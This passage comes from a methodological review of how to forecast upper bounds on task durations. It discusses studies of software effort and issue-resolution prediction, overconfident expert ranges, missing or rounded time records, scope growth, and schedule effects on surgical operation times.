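Bayley and Falessi then tried eight ways of choosing a setting using only the earlier records. Three produced a setting that reached the 90% target on the later records, three did so for the 95% target, and none for the 99% target.

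These results may make the intervals look worse than they were. A setting failed if its measured coverage was even slightly below the target. With about 65 test records, intervals with a true coverage of 90% would fail nearly half the time by chance. In a second data set, on software defects, the default 90% intervals failed because they contained 106 of 119 outcomes, or 89%.

The 99% target was also unrealistic, because a forest's intervals cannot extend beyond the range of past outcomes. If new projects resemble about 130 past ones, even an interval covering that whole range would contain only about 98.5% of new outcomes on average.

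Other studies sort software tasks into classes, which gives less information than an interval. In *A Hybrid Model for Task Completion Effort Estimation*, Dehghan, Blincoe and Damian predicted whether tasks in two IBM projects would take more or less than the median of 300 minutes. The best model that used recorded facts, such as a task's priority and creator, was right for 71% of tasks in one project and 65% in the other. Combining it with models that read the task's title and description raised accuracy by 3% to 8%. But tasks in the class above the median took from just over five hours to 400 hours, so this forecast cannot provide a useful upper bound.

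In *Towards an Interpretable Analysis for Estimating the Resolution Time of Software Issues*, Nastos, Diamantopoulos and colleagues (2025) sorted issues into four classes by resolution time: under half a day, half a day to two days, two to five days, and more than five days. Their model predicted the right class for 50% to 67% of issues across six open-source projects. They split the issues at random between training and testing, so the results don't show how well a model trained on past issues would do on later ones.

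The model also gives a probability for each class, and together these roughly forecast the whole distribution of resolution times. For one performance fault, it gave a 51% chance of resolution within five days and a 49% chance of taking longer. An upper bound meant to hold with more than 51% probability must therefore be longer than five days, but the classes don't show how much longer. Nastos and colleagues also don't test whether events given a 49% probability happen about 49% of the time.

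### Experts' own ranges

Software developers usually give ranges that are too narrow. Bayley and Falessi cite earlier research in which experts' ranges did not contain the outcome often enough to justify high confidence levels such as 90%.

In the running example, someone who gave 35 to 65 minutes as a 90% range for tasks of size 5 would be right only 68% of the time. The correct range is 25 to 75 minutes.

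Bayley and Falessi also describe a study by Jørgensen and Moløkken, who found that ranges that a group agreed on in discussion were more effective than a mechanical combination of individual ranges. One reason may be that averaging the ends of several ranges gives a range of only average width. If everyone is overconfident, that range will usually be too narrow.

Another method, by Jørgensen and Sjøberg, asks the expert only for a point estimate and calculates the range from past estimation errors on similar projects. For example, if 5% of similar projects took less than 0.7 times their estimate and 5% took more than 2.1 times, an estimate of 100 hours gives a 90% interval of 70 to 210 hours.

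A team can check its own ranges without a model. If people give correct 90% ranges for 20 independent tasks, about 18 of the ranges should contain the actual time. The chance that 14 or fewer would is about 1%, so that result would be good evidence of overconfidence.

### Small samples and missing records

Many kinds of human work occur only a few times a year, whereas computing centres can collect thousands of job records in a day. In *Briefest Time to Perform a Series of Preoperative Nerve Blocks*, Epstein, Dexter and colleagues (2021) could not study most kinds of nerve block directly because they had too few cases, even at a hospital that performed many blocks, and no electronic records of the times. They instead used 8,462 spinal anaesthetics to estimate the shortest time that a series of blocks could take. Such substitutes may be useful for lower bounds, but they don't show how long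 the slowest blocks take.

In one of the IBM projects that Dehghan and colleagues studied, staff had recorded the time spent on only 3,968 of 47,327 completed tasks. If people record their time mainly on large tasks, bounds based on those records will be too high for the rest. Before relying on such records, a planner can check whether tasks with and without recorded times differ in type, priority or other facts known for both.

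### Working time and waiting time

Dehghan and colleagues point out that a task needing a few hours of work may wait for months because it has low priority. The elapsed time from opening to closing such a task depends mostly on how long it waits in the queue. A planner needs elapsed time to promise a date and working time to decide how many staff to hire.

Nastos and colleagues separate the time before work starts, the time during work and the time after the issue is resolved. They treat the time during work as the developer's actual effort, but it is the time between two status changes, so it can include nights, weekends and work on other issues.

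In *Improving preoperative prediction of surgery duration*, the procedure itself took an average of 64% of the recorded time in operations with a single procedure, and other tasks took the rest. A bound on the surgeon's working time would therefore be much too low for booking the room.

Times that people report from memory are even less precise. Shape of Code's *A surprising retrospective task estimation dataset* describes a survey in which 24,494 people estimated how long they had spent answering it. Over 60% of the estimates were round numbers. 18% of people answered 20 minutes, although the recorded time was 20 minutes for only 8.5%.

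Rounding can make different quantiles equal. In the software records described earlier, developers reported exactly one hour for so many of the tasks estimated at one hour that every quantile from about τ = 0.27 to τ = 0.70 is one hour. A regression on such data can miss real differences between tasks unless they are large enough to change the round number people report.

### Changing scope

A model should use only information available when the planner needs the forecast. Bayley and Falessi rejected lines of code as a measure of size for their defect forecasts, partly because nobody knows that number when planning a release. They used the number of change requests and planned tasks instead. Dehghan and colleagues likewise excluded information that usually becomes available only after someone assigns the task to a developer.

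Fitting a model to final sizes and then applying it to planned sizes makes the bounds too low if tasks tend to grow. Suppose half the tasks planned as size 5 in the running example grow to size 7. The 95% upper bound for size 5 is 75 minutes, but 41% of size-7 tasks take longer than that, so 23% of all tasks planned as size 5 would exceed the bound instead of 5%.

Fitting the model to planned sizes would make its bounds account for tasks growing after they are planned, as long as they keep growing about as often and as much as before. This requires the organisation to save the original plan when someone updates a task's description or size.

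### When the schedule affects the work

How fast people work can depend on the schedule. Wang, Cabrera and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical and Nonclinical Effects on Operative Duration*, analysed 2,451 chest operations at a Chinese hospital. Operations were about 6% shorter for each additional operation the surgeon had that day. They were also shorter when a room had more operations, up to four a day, but longer beyond that.

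Surgeons may work faster on busy days, as Wang and colleagues conclude, but schedulers may also put more operations on a day when they expect each one to be short. The analysis accounts for 11 types of surgery, but operations of the same type can still differ in difficulty. It explains only about 20% of the variation in the logarithm of past durations, and does not test forecasts on new operations.

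If short operations merely tend to be scheduled on the same day, a planner will not make them faster by adding another. A forecast can still use the number of operations, as long as the hospital keeps scheduling the same way.

Kabata and colleagues use the scheduled duration as a predictor, so their model draws on what the hospital already knows about an operation. If the hospital set scheduled durations from the model's own forecasts, they would no longer give the model the same independent information. The hospital could preserve that information by continuing to record the surgeon's estimate before anyone sees the forecast. It could also check coverage again on operations scheduled with the new bounds.
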